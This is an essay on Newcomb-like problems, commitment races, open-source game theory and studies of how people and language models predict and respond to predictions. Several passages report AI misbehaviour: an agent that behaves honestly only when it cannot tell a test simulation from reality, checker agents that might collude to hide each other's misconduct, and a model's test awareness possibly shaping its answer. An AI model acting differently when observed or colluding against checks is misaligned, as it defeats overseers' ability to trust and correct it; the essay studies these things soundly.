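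This assumes that the simulation reveals exactly what the AI will do. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, consider an AI that chooses at random, so that simulating it reveals only the odds. In their version, Alice and Bob, who owns the AI, each gain $20,000 if it cooperates, and Alice loses $100,000 to Bob if it defects. If the AI cooperates with probability p, Alice gains on average by trusting it when

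20p − 100(1 − p) > 0,

or p above about 83 percent. Bob can therefore lower the AI's probability of cooperating almost to that point without losing her trust once she has simulated it. But then her gain is too small to cover the cost of simulating, so she doesn't simulate, and she walks away. As in the division of 100 units, the foreseen side takes everything the predictor will put up with, and here that ruins the deal for both.

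Alice does better if she also has the option of trusting the AI partially. Under partial trust, she and Bob each gain $10,000 if the AI cooperates, and she loses $25,000 to Bob if it doesn't. With this option, she prefers full trust only if p is above about 88 percent. Bob earns more when she trusts him fully, so he has a reason not to let p fall below that figure. At 88 percent, full trust earns Alice almost $6,000 on average, which can pay for a cheap simulation. The option of partial trust protects her much as the predictor's earnings elsewhere protected the predictor.

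The AI's own uncertainty can also restrain it. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) describes an AI agent that gets 1 from investing a user's money and 3 from stealing it. The user first runs the agent once in simulation, and the agent gets nothing if it steals there. It can't tell the simulation from reality, so it has to steal with the same probability p in both. Its expected payoff is

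(1 − p)[(1 − p) × 1 + p × 3] = (1 − p)(1 + 2p).

The payoff is highest when p is 25 percent, so one simulation isn't enough to make the agent honest. With two independent simulations, the payoff becomes (1 − p)²(1 + 2p), which is highest when p is 0. An agent that could recognize the simulations would behave well in both and then steal.

Foresight can also destroy trust. In another example from Kovařík and colleagues, two people could each earn 100 from a joint business, but one of them must then protect their share with a password. If the other could easily simulate how that person chooses a password, they would learn it and steal the money. The first person would expect this and refuse to start the business.

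### When both sides can predict

So far, only one side has had foresight. A weaker agent that can't simulate a stronger one may still be able to predict it by reasoning about how the stronger agent uses its forecasts.

The main example in the online discussion comes from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, who credit it to Vladimir Slepnev. A human and an AI agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each gets the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. The agent can simulate the human completely and follows UDT, a decision theory under which you choose the best policy instead of the best act. The human can't simulate the agent but reasons, "If I write 9, it will foresee that and write 1." The human writes 9 and gets $9, while the agent writes 1 and gets $1, even though it is the better predictor.

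People call this problem "agent simulates predictor". The human can benefit even if the agent's prediction is imperfect. In a smaller version, each side writes 1 or 2, and the numbers can total at most 3. Writing 1 always pays the human $1. If the agent's prediction is right with probability p, writing 2 pays the human $2p on average, so writing 2 is better whenever p is above 50 percent.

The human's reasoning depends on the assumption that the agent will give way. If the agent's policy is to write 5 whatever it foresees, a human who writes 9 gets nothing. One participant asks why the agent doesn't turn itself into one that always writes 9. That would work if the human would notice the change and write 1, but if the human has already settled on 9, both would get nothing. Having more computing power doesn't help the agent determine which of them should give way.

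### The race to commit first

If committing to a position makes others give way, you want to commit before they do. Your rival has the same incentive, and the result is called a commitment race. Learning more can be a disadvantage, because once you know your rival is committed, your best reply is to give way. You may therefore want to commit before you find out. But if you commit before thinking about your rival, you can't check whether your commitment is compatible with theirs.

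Suppose that two agents will split 100 units equally if neither commits. Before bargaining, either can commit to demanding 60, which leaves 40 for the other if it hasn't committed. If both commit, they get nothing. The payoffs have the same order as in the game of Chicken. If neither can see the other's commitment in time, there is an equilibrium in which each commits 20 percent of the time. Each then expects 48 units whether it commits (0.8 × 60) or not (0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 50). Both commit and get nothing 4 percent of the time.

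Greedier demands do far more damage. If each agent can commit to demanding 90, the probability of committing in this kind of equilibrium rises to 80 percent. Both agents then lose everything 64 percent of the time, and each gets 18 on average. UDT doesn't rule this out, because two agents that choose good policies can each expect the other's policy to give way.

You can limit the damage by committing to refuse only some of the time. If a rival demands 60, you could accept the remaining 40 with 80 percent probability. The rival would then get an average of 0.8 × 60 = 48, less than the 50 from an equal split, so a rival that foresees your policy has no reason to make the demand. If a rival makes it anyway, you still get an average of 32 instead of nothing. But both sides have to agree that an equal split is the right starting point.

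*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) simulates nuclear crises between language models that carry the same danger. Two models each control a nuclear-armed state and choose their moves simultaneously for up to 40 turns, after declaring their intentions. Neither sees the other's move before choosing, so both may escalate, each predicting that the other will back down. Each can use the other's declarations to predict its moves, but has to decide whether to trust them.

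### Programs that read each other

When players act through programs that can read each other's code, each program has access to the other player's commitment. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that reads the other's code and then acts. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

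*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea using the Prisoner's Dilemma. In its version, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets −1. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, so two players who simply choose acts both defect.

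Tennenholtz's solution was a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Two copies cooperate and get 2 each. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 0, so neither player has a reason to switch programs. The weakness is that the program also defects against one that would behave identically but has an extra space in its code.

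A later design looks for proofs instead of identical code. The program cooperates if it can find a proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects. As long as its proof system proves only truths, nobody can exploit it, because it never cooperates with a program that will defect.

Two copies of this program would cooperate with each other, though this is harder to see. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so it would be consistent for both to cooperate and for both to defect. The proof that they cooperate uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let S be the statement that the program cooperates with its copy. If there is a short enough proof of S, the program will find it and cooperate, so S will be true. The proof system can prove this conditional from the program's code. By Löb's theorem, a system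 that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. So a proof of S exists, and both copies find it and cooperate. Andrew Critch showed that a version of this argument works when programs can search only for proofs of limited length, provided that the limit is high enough.

Small differences between such programs can decide who gains. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout the proof-seeking cooperator produces a more trusting program, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Duclaux and colleagues solved the open problem of what happens when the two meet. They showed that the swap, which turns each program into the other, also reverses what each one does, so the two must make opposite moves. Since nobody can exploit the proof-seeking cooperator, it defects and the more trusting program cooperates.

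These programs do well in the Prisoner's Dilemma because both players prefer the same agreement to no agreement, whereas in Chicken each player prefers a different agreement. A program that always drives straight will get its best outcome against any program that reads its code and makes the best reply. Reading code therefore doesn't end the race to commit, although it can prevent a crash if one side can still change its move when it reads the other's program.

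### Experiments with visible strategies

For a long time, programs were bad at analyzing each other's code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code. The top three programs ignored it and played at random.

Language models are much better at this. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models 239 human-written programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time with comments and informative class names removed, and 84 percent of the time with nearly all the names in the code scrambled. This shows that models can predict how a program treats a simple opponent, which is easier than predicting a program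 that reads and reacts to their own code.

In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Over ten stages, each agent could read its opponent's previous program and revise its own. The researchers told some agents to maximize their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to use deception where it helped. The deceptive and purely self-interested agents took only moderate advantage of the cooperative ones. After the first stage, the programs analyzed their opponent's code less. The agents adapted mostly between stages, by rewriting their programs in response to what they had seen.

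The researchers then used the average payoffs to calculate which kinds of agent would spread if successful ones became more common. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In a game where agents collected colored coins on a grid, purely self-interested agents took over. Visible code therefore didn't guarantee cooperation, and the result depended on the game.

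Glass tested strategies written in ordinary English instead of code. One player has 60 units and, after reading the other's strategy, can either split them equally or keep them all. Nine strategies played both roles in every pairing, with Claude Opus 4.6 judging what each would do. Glass assumed that extra units are worth less the more a player already has, so receiving one equal share makes up for giving about five.

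| Strategy | Rule | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share with those who would share with you | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperators, but not with those who share with everyone | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | Treat others as they would treat someone who always shares | 57.7 |
| Generous | Always share | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Always keep everything | 40.4 |

The other four strategies, all conditional, scored between 52.9 and 56.3. Two other models agreed with the original judge on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions, so the scores don't depend much on which of these models was the judge. But the way the judge handles circular rules does affect them. When two Mirrors meet, either sharing or keeping fits their rule, and they shared only because the judge chose that. The proof-seeking programs' cooperation, by contrast, follows from Löb's theorem.

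Glass also calculated which strategies would spread if high scorers were strongly favored, and found two stable results. About 80 percent of 2,000 random starting mixtures led to a population with Mirror, Cooperation coalition and another conditional strategy, where those who always share almost disappeared. In the rest, Chivalry survived and protected those who always share. Even when everyone can read everyone else's strategy, the outcome can depend on which norm is common at the start.

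Real agents usually know less than this about each other. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) studies language models that learn only how similar they are to each other. In one version, both agents have answered the same benchmark questions, and each learns the percentage similarity between their decision-making, calculated from those answers. The paper reports that such signals can lead the models to cooperate.

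Duclaux and colleagues varied how much information eight simple programs had about each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma. When each could read the other's code, the game had equilibria with full, partial and no cooperation. But when they simulated populations in which more successful programs became more common, every population ended up cooperating fully. They then gave each program only the probabilities of facing different opponents. A program cooperated if its opponent was likely enough to be one it would normally cooperate with.

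Cooperation appeared abruptly as signals became more informative. When programs required a probability of 80 percent, and signals removed 47 percent of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48 percent, full cooperation became possible, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency. The exact thresholds depend on the eight programs and on an assumption about two pairings whose outcomes depend on an unsolved problem in logic. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still supported full cooperation, but without a single threshold.

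Cooperation between the players can be bad for everyone else. If developers use one AI agent to check another, the two might cooperate by hiding each other's misconduct, so Duclaux and colleagues suggest controlling what such agents can learn about each other. They also prove that information helps players cooperate only if it reveals something about how the players will act. Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other player but makes a different move. Then, if the players don't randomize, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the ordinary game, so both players defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

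## How well do AI systems predict choices, and how do people and AI agents respond?

In the standard Newcomb problem, EDT recommends taking one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05 percent of the time. Modern AI systems can probably beat that, but most published accuracy figures don't measure how often a forecast about one person comes true.

### Predicting one person

In *Centaur* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues trained Meta's language model Llama further on more than 10 million choices made by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. They tested the resulting model, also called Centaur, on participants whose data they had held back. The model used each person's earlier choices in an experiment to assign a probability to each option for the next choice.

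The paper scores models by the average of −log(probability given to what the person actually did), so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, specialized psychological models 0.56, and Llama without the extra training 0.58. A score of 0.44 means Centaur typically gave people's actual choices a probability of e^(−0.44), or about 64 percent, compared with 57 percent for the psychological models and 56 percent for Llama.

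These figures are the probabilities assigned to the choices people made, not hit rates. A forecaster who always gave the correct one of two options a 64 percent probability would be right every time if it picked the option it thought more likely. Centaur also had a record of the same person's similar choices, which a predictor would lack if you were facing Newcomb's boxes for the first time.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that Centaur predicts some people's decisions well, but questions whether this shows that it works as human minds do. The answer doesn't matter for EDT, which needs only a correlation between forecast and choice, but it can matter for FDT, whose advice depends on whether the predictor carries out the same reasoning as you.

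Other researchers build "digital twins", language models that imitate a particular person using information about them. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier test in which twins were 72 percent accurate on new questions. They were 88 percent as accurate as people who were asked again and tried to reproduce their own answers, which means people matched themselves about 82 percent of the time.

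Peng and colleagues then ran a harder test, with 19 new studies and 164 outcomes, such as how likely someone was to share an article. Each twin had its human counterpart's answers to more than 500 questions. The closeness score in the table is 1 minus the average gap between the person's answer and the twin's, divided by the range of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the score is 0.833.

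| What the model knew about the person | Closeness | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and it answered at random | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Random answers score 0.629 on closeness, so the twins' 0.748 is only a modest improvement. The correlations are more informative because they show how well the twins captured differences between people, which they did only weakly. The twins weren't especially good at predicting averages either, since their average answer differed significantly from the human average for 105 of the 164 outcomes.

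Newcomb's predictor needs to tell people apart, so even a perfect forecast of the average choice isn't enough. Without that ability, it could be right about most people and still give nobody a reason to take one box, like the being that predicts "one box" every time. To give people a reason, the share of one-boxers it predicts correctly plus the share of two-boxers it predicts correctly must exceed 1.001.

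If the predictor forecasts one-boxing as often as people do it, that total is 1 plus the correlation between forecasts and choices. A correlation above 0.001 is therefore enough for EDT to recommend one box. At 0.20, close to what the twins achieved, one-boxing would be worth

0.20 × $1,000,000 − $1,000 = $199,000

more on average. This is only a rough guide, because nobody tested the twins on Newcomb's problem.

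Predicting an AI system takes different skills from predicting a person. Binz and colleagues had Centaur play a game in which participants guess how others will act. It guessed human choices correctly 64 percent of the time, but an artificial agent's choices only 35 percent. The original human players did much the same. A predictor that can read an agent's code has an advantage, as in the tests where a language model predicted 88 percent of simple programs correctly.

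### When people think an AI has predicted them

In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) turned Newcomb's problem into an experiment with real money. Box A held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI system had predicted that the player would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. Players knew that the contents were already settled, but not how accurate the AI was. In fact, the AI made no real predictions. In Study 1, for example, the researchers' program put $3 in Box B for everyone.

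Across four studies, 1,305 people took part. The table shows the results of the first three.

| Study | What settled the outcome | Share choosing one box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (200 people) | AI system | 41% |
| | Random wheel | 26% |
| 2 (601 people) | AI system, no conversation | 45% |
| | AI system, after a conversation | 42% |
| | Random generator | 15.3% |
| 3 (303 people, imaginary situations) | AI system | 26.7% |
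| | Human expert | 36.6% |
| | No prediction | 10.6% |

In Study 2, some players first exchanged eight messages with a chatbot that asked about luck and regret, then claimed to know what they would do next. The conversation made no significant difference. Across Studies 1 and 2, the AI multiplied the odds of one-boxing by 3.39. Odds are the share who take one box divided by the share who don't, so this doesn't mean 3.39 times as many people took one box. In Study 2, the share who did nearly tripled.

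Naito and Shirado calculate that one-boxing reduced earnings by 10.7 percent if Box B was always full and by 42.9 percent if it was always empty. Both figures come from comparing the two choices with the box's contents held fixed, which is how a two-boxer compares them. This is fair here because the contents didn't depend on the player, but one-boxers would have earned more than two-boxers if the AI had been accurate enough.

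It would have had to be quite accurate, because the sure prize was a third of the large one. By the formula for the standard problem, EDT recommends one box only if the predictor is right more than

½ + 1/(2 × 3) = 66.7 percent

of the time. After choosing, players in Study 2 estimated how often the AI would predict the choice they had made. The average was 62.1 percent without the conversation and 62.9 percent with it. At 62 percent accuracy, the expected values are

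- Taking only Box B: 0.62 × $3 = $1.86
- Taking both boxes: $1 + 0.38 × $3 = $2.14.

Someone who followed EDT and held the average belief would therefore take both boxes. But individual beliefs differed, so the one-boxers may have applied EDT correctly. If 40 percent of players thought the AI was 80 percent accurate and the rest thought it was 50 percent accurate, the average would also be 62 percent, and EDT would recommend taking one box to the 40 percent.

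One-boxers and two-boxers didn't differ significantly in their estimates of the AI's accuracy, so trust in its accuracy can't by itself explain who took one box.

The survey also collected only one of the two estimates that EDT requires from each player. It asked how often the AI would predict the choice the player had made, so one-boxers estimated its accuracy for one-boxing and two-boxers its accuracy for two-boxing. A player might think the AI would correctly predict one-boxing 62 percent of the time and two-boxing 75 percent of the time. For this player, one box is worth 0.62 × $3 = $1.86 and both are worth $1 + 0.25 × $3 = $1.75, so EDT recommends one box after all.

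Naito and Shirado suggest that people differ in how closely they connect their final choice with the one they expected to make, which is what the AI would have foreseen. People who see a close connection reason as EDT recommends, and people who see none reason as CDT recommends. A statistical model that mixed both kinds of reasoning fitted the choices slightly better than a purely evidential one and much better than a purely causal one. The researchers also found some evidence that the AI made evidential reasoning more common, but they put the probability at 82.6 percent and accept that this isn't decisive.

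Some players' explanations fit neither theory. One player took only Box B because they expected the AI to predict that they would cautiously take both boxes. But if the AI had predicted both, Box B would have been empty. Neither theory recommends taking one box when a random generator sets the contents of Box B, so the 15.3 percent who did so must have had other reasons, such as a taste for gambling or a misunderstanding of the rules.

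The players' beliefs about free will and determinism had no detectable connection with their choices. This fits the earlier point that people can agree about free will and still disagree about the boxes. One-boxing was more common among players who knew more about AI and among those who were more willing to take risks.

In one of Study 3's scenarios, a company has already decided whether to offer you a job, based on a prediction of whether you will interview elsewhere. One participant turned down the other interview so as not to "jeopardize" the offer. That sounds more like a belief that the decision could still change than like evidential reasoning. Human experts influenced people more than AI did, so the effect isn't specific to AI.

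### What happened when the predictions failed

In Study 4, 201 people played five rounds and saw the prediction and the result after each one. For half, the AI always predicted one box, and for the other half it always predicted both. One-boxing held steady in the first group and declined in the second. In the last round, 30.6 percent of the second group still took only Box B, twice the share that did so with the random generator in Study 2.

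Naito and Shirado describe this as persisting after five failed predictions in a row, which overstates what players had seen. Players choosing in the fifth round had seen only four results, and the prediction of "both boxes" had failed only when they took one. A player who had taken both boxes four times had seen four correct predictions. Under EDT, that record could be a good reason to try taking one box, but a player who had already done so four times and found nothing would have little reason to try it again.

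The AI's accuracy across both groups rose from 50.7 to 59.2 percent because the players changed their behavior, while its predictions stayed the same. Players who learn that the AI always makes the same prediction earn the most by taking both boxes, whichever prediction it is. Taking both makes a prediction of "both boxes" correct and a prediction of "one box" wrong. The rise in accuracy alone could be mistaken for evidence that the AI was learning to predict people better.

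### Acting to get a good sign

People sometimes reason evidentially when no predictor is involved. In a 1984 study, the psychologists George Quattrone and Amos Tversky asked students to hold an arm in painfully cold water, exercise, and then put the arm in the water again. Before the second attempt, they told the students that people have one of two types of heart, and that one type is linked to a longer life. They told some students that people with the healthier type can bear the cold for longer after exercise, and told others that they can bear it for less time. The students tended to change how long they kept their arm in the water in the direction that suggested they had the healthier type.

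Keeping your arm in cold water doesn't give you a better heart, so under CDT the students had no reason to do it. But most of them denied trying to change their result, so it's hard to say they were following EDT. If you know you held out only to get the good sign, holding out is little evidence about your heart. The students may have been reassured only because they didn't notice what they were doing.

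In a second experiment, Quattrone and Tversky described an imaginary election. People were more willing to vote if they believed the result depended on turnout among their own party's supporters than if they believed it depended on unaligned voters. One vote adds the same amount to the total in both cases, but in the first case, deciding to vote is also evidence that other supporters will turn out.

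Professional philosophers have had more time to think about such cases, and many still decline to choose. In Bourget and Chalmers's 2014 PhilPapers survey, 47 percent didn't choose between taking one box and taking both. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an essay on LessWrong, reports that about 31 percent favored taking both in that survey and about 39 percent did in the 2020 one. Among the philosophers who picked a side in the earlier survey, 40 percent chose one box, close to the share in Naito and Shirado's AI games. The similarity probably means little, because the philosophers were considering a much better predictor and a large prize worth 1,000 times the small one.

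### Resisting a forecast

Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024), in *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, studied people who saw the AI's prediction before they chose, unlike Naito and Shirado's players. They used the dictator game, in which one person decides how much of a sum of money to give to another. Their program, trained on about 15,700 earlier decisions, used basic demographic facts to predict whether someone would give 0–25, 25–50 or 50–100 percent.

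A perfectly self-interested or perfectly generous person has no reason to change their mind after seeing a forecast of their choice that affects nobody's payoff. But psychologists have found that people who feel that something threatens their freedom often do the opposite, a response called reactance.

Participants who saw their forecast gave less on average, but they didn't move outside the predicted range significantly more often. The ranges were wide, so someone could give less and still stay within them. But people who scored high on a reactance questionnaire did tend to give less than the predicted range.

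In another version, a person from an earlier experiment decided whether each participant would see the forecast. Giving fell most when this person chose to withhold it. Those participants may have resented that decision, since they couldn't have been defying a forecast they hadn't seen.

Gorny and colleagues also describe a 1975 experiment by Hannah and others in which people chose between designs on cards. The researchers told them that a personality test had predicted their choices with low, medium or high accuracy. People went against the predictions more often when they believed the accuracy was medium or high. So a predictor's reputation for accuracy can make people harder to predict if they know the forecast. In Newcomb's problem, that reputation gives them a reason to take one box.

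### Language models and Newcomb-like problems

In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of multiple-choice questions about situations like Newcomb's problem. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the set now contains 537 questions. 407 of them have correct answers, and ask, for example, what CDT would recommend in a given case. Random guessing scores 40 percent on these. The other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether someone should take one box.

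Oesterheld and colleagues found that models which did better on the questions with correct answers were also more likely to favor EDT on the others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports the same pattern among recent Claude models. These recent models also favored EDT more often when they had more computing time to think.

This doesn't show that EDT is correct. A model can work out very well what each theory recommends without being able to judge which one to follow. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* suggests several other explanations, including that people who write about decision theory online may favor one-boxing, and that the people who rate models' answers may prefer those that sound cooperative.

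The label "EDT" may also be wrong. EDT and FDT agree on most of the questions, and only a few cases separate them, according to a comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of an earlier Claude model. Anthropic looked at 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 had worked out what FDT or a similar theory would recommend. In 90 of them, the model concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always followed their shared recommendation. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT rather than EDT, and it followed FDT in 10.

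One of those cases is called XOR blackmail. There may be a scandal that would cost you $150 million. A perfect predictor knows whether there is one and sends you a letter asking for $100 million only if either there is no scandal and you will pay, or there is a scandal and you will refuse. You receive the letter. Paying would be evidence that there is no scandal, so EDT recommends paying and losing $100 million instead of $150 million. CDT recommends refusing, because paying can't prevent the scandal.

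FDT also recommends refusing, because it compares policies. Let s be the probability of a scandal. In millions of dollars, a policy of refusing costs 150s on average, whereas a policy of paying costs

150s + 100(1 − s),

because the predictor will ask you for money whenever there is no scandal. If s is 1 percent, refusing costs $1.5 million on average and paying costs $100.5 million.

Mythos 5 refused to pay, but it also recognized the problem from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper and worked out which answer seemed to be expected. Anthropic notes that the model's awareness of being tested may have influenced its choice. Its refusal is therefore weak evidence of what it would do with real money.

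*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* describes an informal test of seven leading models from early 2026. All seven took one box. The six that answered a question about the smoking lesion all chose to smoke, which fits both FDT and the versions of EDT that use the tickle defense. The essay then cuts the large prize from $1,000,000 to $1,001. With the smaller prize, EDT recommends one box only if the predictor is more than 99.95 percent accurate. At 99 percent accuracy, taking one box is worth about $991 and taking both is worth about $1,010.

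Two models, DeepSeek and Kimi, switched to taking both boxes. Grok did the same calculation as DeepSeek but still took only one box, so it wasn't following EDT in that case. The author asked each question only once or a few times, and small changes in wording changed the models' confidence, so the test is better evidence of what models tend to recommend than of any settled theory behind their recommendations.

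### Facing a copy

Two copies of a language model can face a situation much like Newcomb's problem, since each one's choice is evidence of the other's. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* tested nine models in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, varying how similar each was told it was to the other player from 0 to 100 percent. Six models always defected at 0 percent and always cooperated at 100 percent, with full cooperation starting somewhere between 60 and 80 percent.

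The other three models behaved differently. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level of similarity, often reasoning, in line with CDT, that it had no control over a separate player. GPT-4o sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 percent of the time when the similarity was 80 percent, but never when it was higher.

How similar the players must be for EDT to recommend cooperating depends on what a model assumes the other player does when it doesn't copy the model's choice. Suppose two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0 each, but if only one player defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Let s be the probability that the other player copies your choice. If it otherwise defects, cooperating is worth s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1 and defecting is worth 0, so EDT recommends cooperating when s is above 50 percent. If it otherwise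 does the opposite of what you do, defecting is worth 2(1 − s), and the threshold rises to 75 percent. Most models made the first assumption, though a few of their answers used the second.

The models weren't very sensitive to where the similarity score came from. Changing the questions used to calculate it made little difference, and the Gemini and Claude models responded even to random scores. Three models cooperated at least sometimes when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. When models rated their similarity by reading each other's reasoning, the ratings were consistently high. Naito and Shirado's players likewise accepted an AI's predictive power without proof.

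### Agents that learn from rewards

Training can change how a model reasons about its copies. The LessWrong post *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* describes an experiment with Kimi K2.6, a language model from Moonshot AI. The model played the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs above against samples of its own answers. Reinforcement learning then made the model more likely to repeat answers that scored above the group's average.

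If a share c of the samples cooperate, a cooperating answer earns 2c − 1 on average and a defecting answer earns 2c. Defecting earns 1 more on average whatever c is, so training favors it. The model ended up defecting against its copies and earned 0. It would have earned 1 by always cooperating.

The training also changed the model's stated views, making it 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct theory. On the attitude questions from Oesterheld's set, 24 of its answers changed from EDT to CDT and two changed from CDT to EDT. The researchers designed the training to make this effect easy to produce, so the effect may be much weaker in the training that companies use.

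Ordinary learning agents have a similar problem in repeated Newcomb games. Suppose an agent usually takes one box, and the predictor bases its forecast on that habit. When the agent experiments by taking both boxes, it will probably get the large prize as well as the small one. It learns that taking both pays more, so it takes both more often, until the predictor expects this and leaves out the large prize.

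In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that avoids this by comparing policies instead of single acts. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of how to choose when you can't give every possibility a probability. The agent works out each policy's worst result across the possibilities it considers, then chooses the policy whose worst result is best. Suppose one slot machine pays out between 30 and 70 percent of the time and another between 40 and 80 percent, and an unknown rival may be setting the odds. The agent always plays the second machine, which gives it at least a 40 percent chance of a payout.

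In one test, the agent had to learn which of two machines gave rewards more often, but in "risky" worlds the better machine sometimes caused a huge loss. When 99 percent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent suffered such a loss in 4 percent of runs. An ordinary agent that initially assumed that only 1 percent of worlds were risky suffered one in 65 percent of runs, but it did as well as the infra-Bayesian agent when it started with the right figure. When 99 percent of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution lowered its score. It typically fell 39.6 points short of the best possible result, compared with 0.4 for the ordinary agent.

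In the Newcomb test, the small prize is $1 and the large one is $10. The agent chooses a probability p of taking one box. A predictor with accuracy α reads this policy and forecasts "one box" with probability

q = p(2α − 1) + (1 − α).

The agent's average winnings are 10q + (1 − p). Raising p from 0 to 1 changes them by 10(2α − 1) − 1, which is positive when the accuracy α is above 55 percent. The agent therefore takes one box above that accuracy and both boxes below it.

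The agent takes one box because it chooses a policy that the predictor then reads. Aryal and colleagues give it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy at the start, so it doesn't learn this choice from experience. It also has no uncertainty about which game it is in, so pessimism doesn't explain the choice. Aryal and colleagues contrast the agent with followers of CDT, who would take both boxes. But in their program the policy influences the forecast, so a follower of CDT who could choose a binding policy before the forecast would also take one box.
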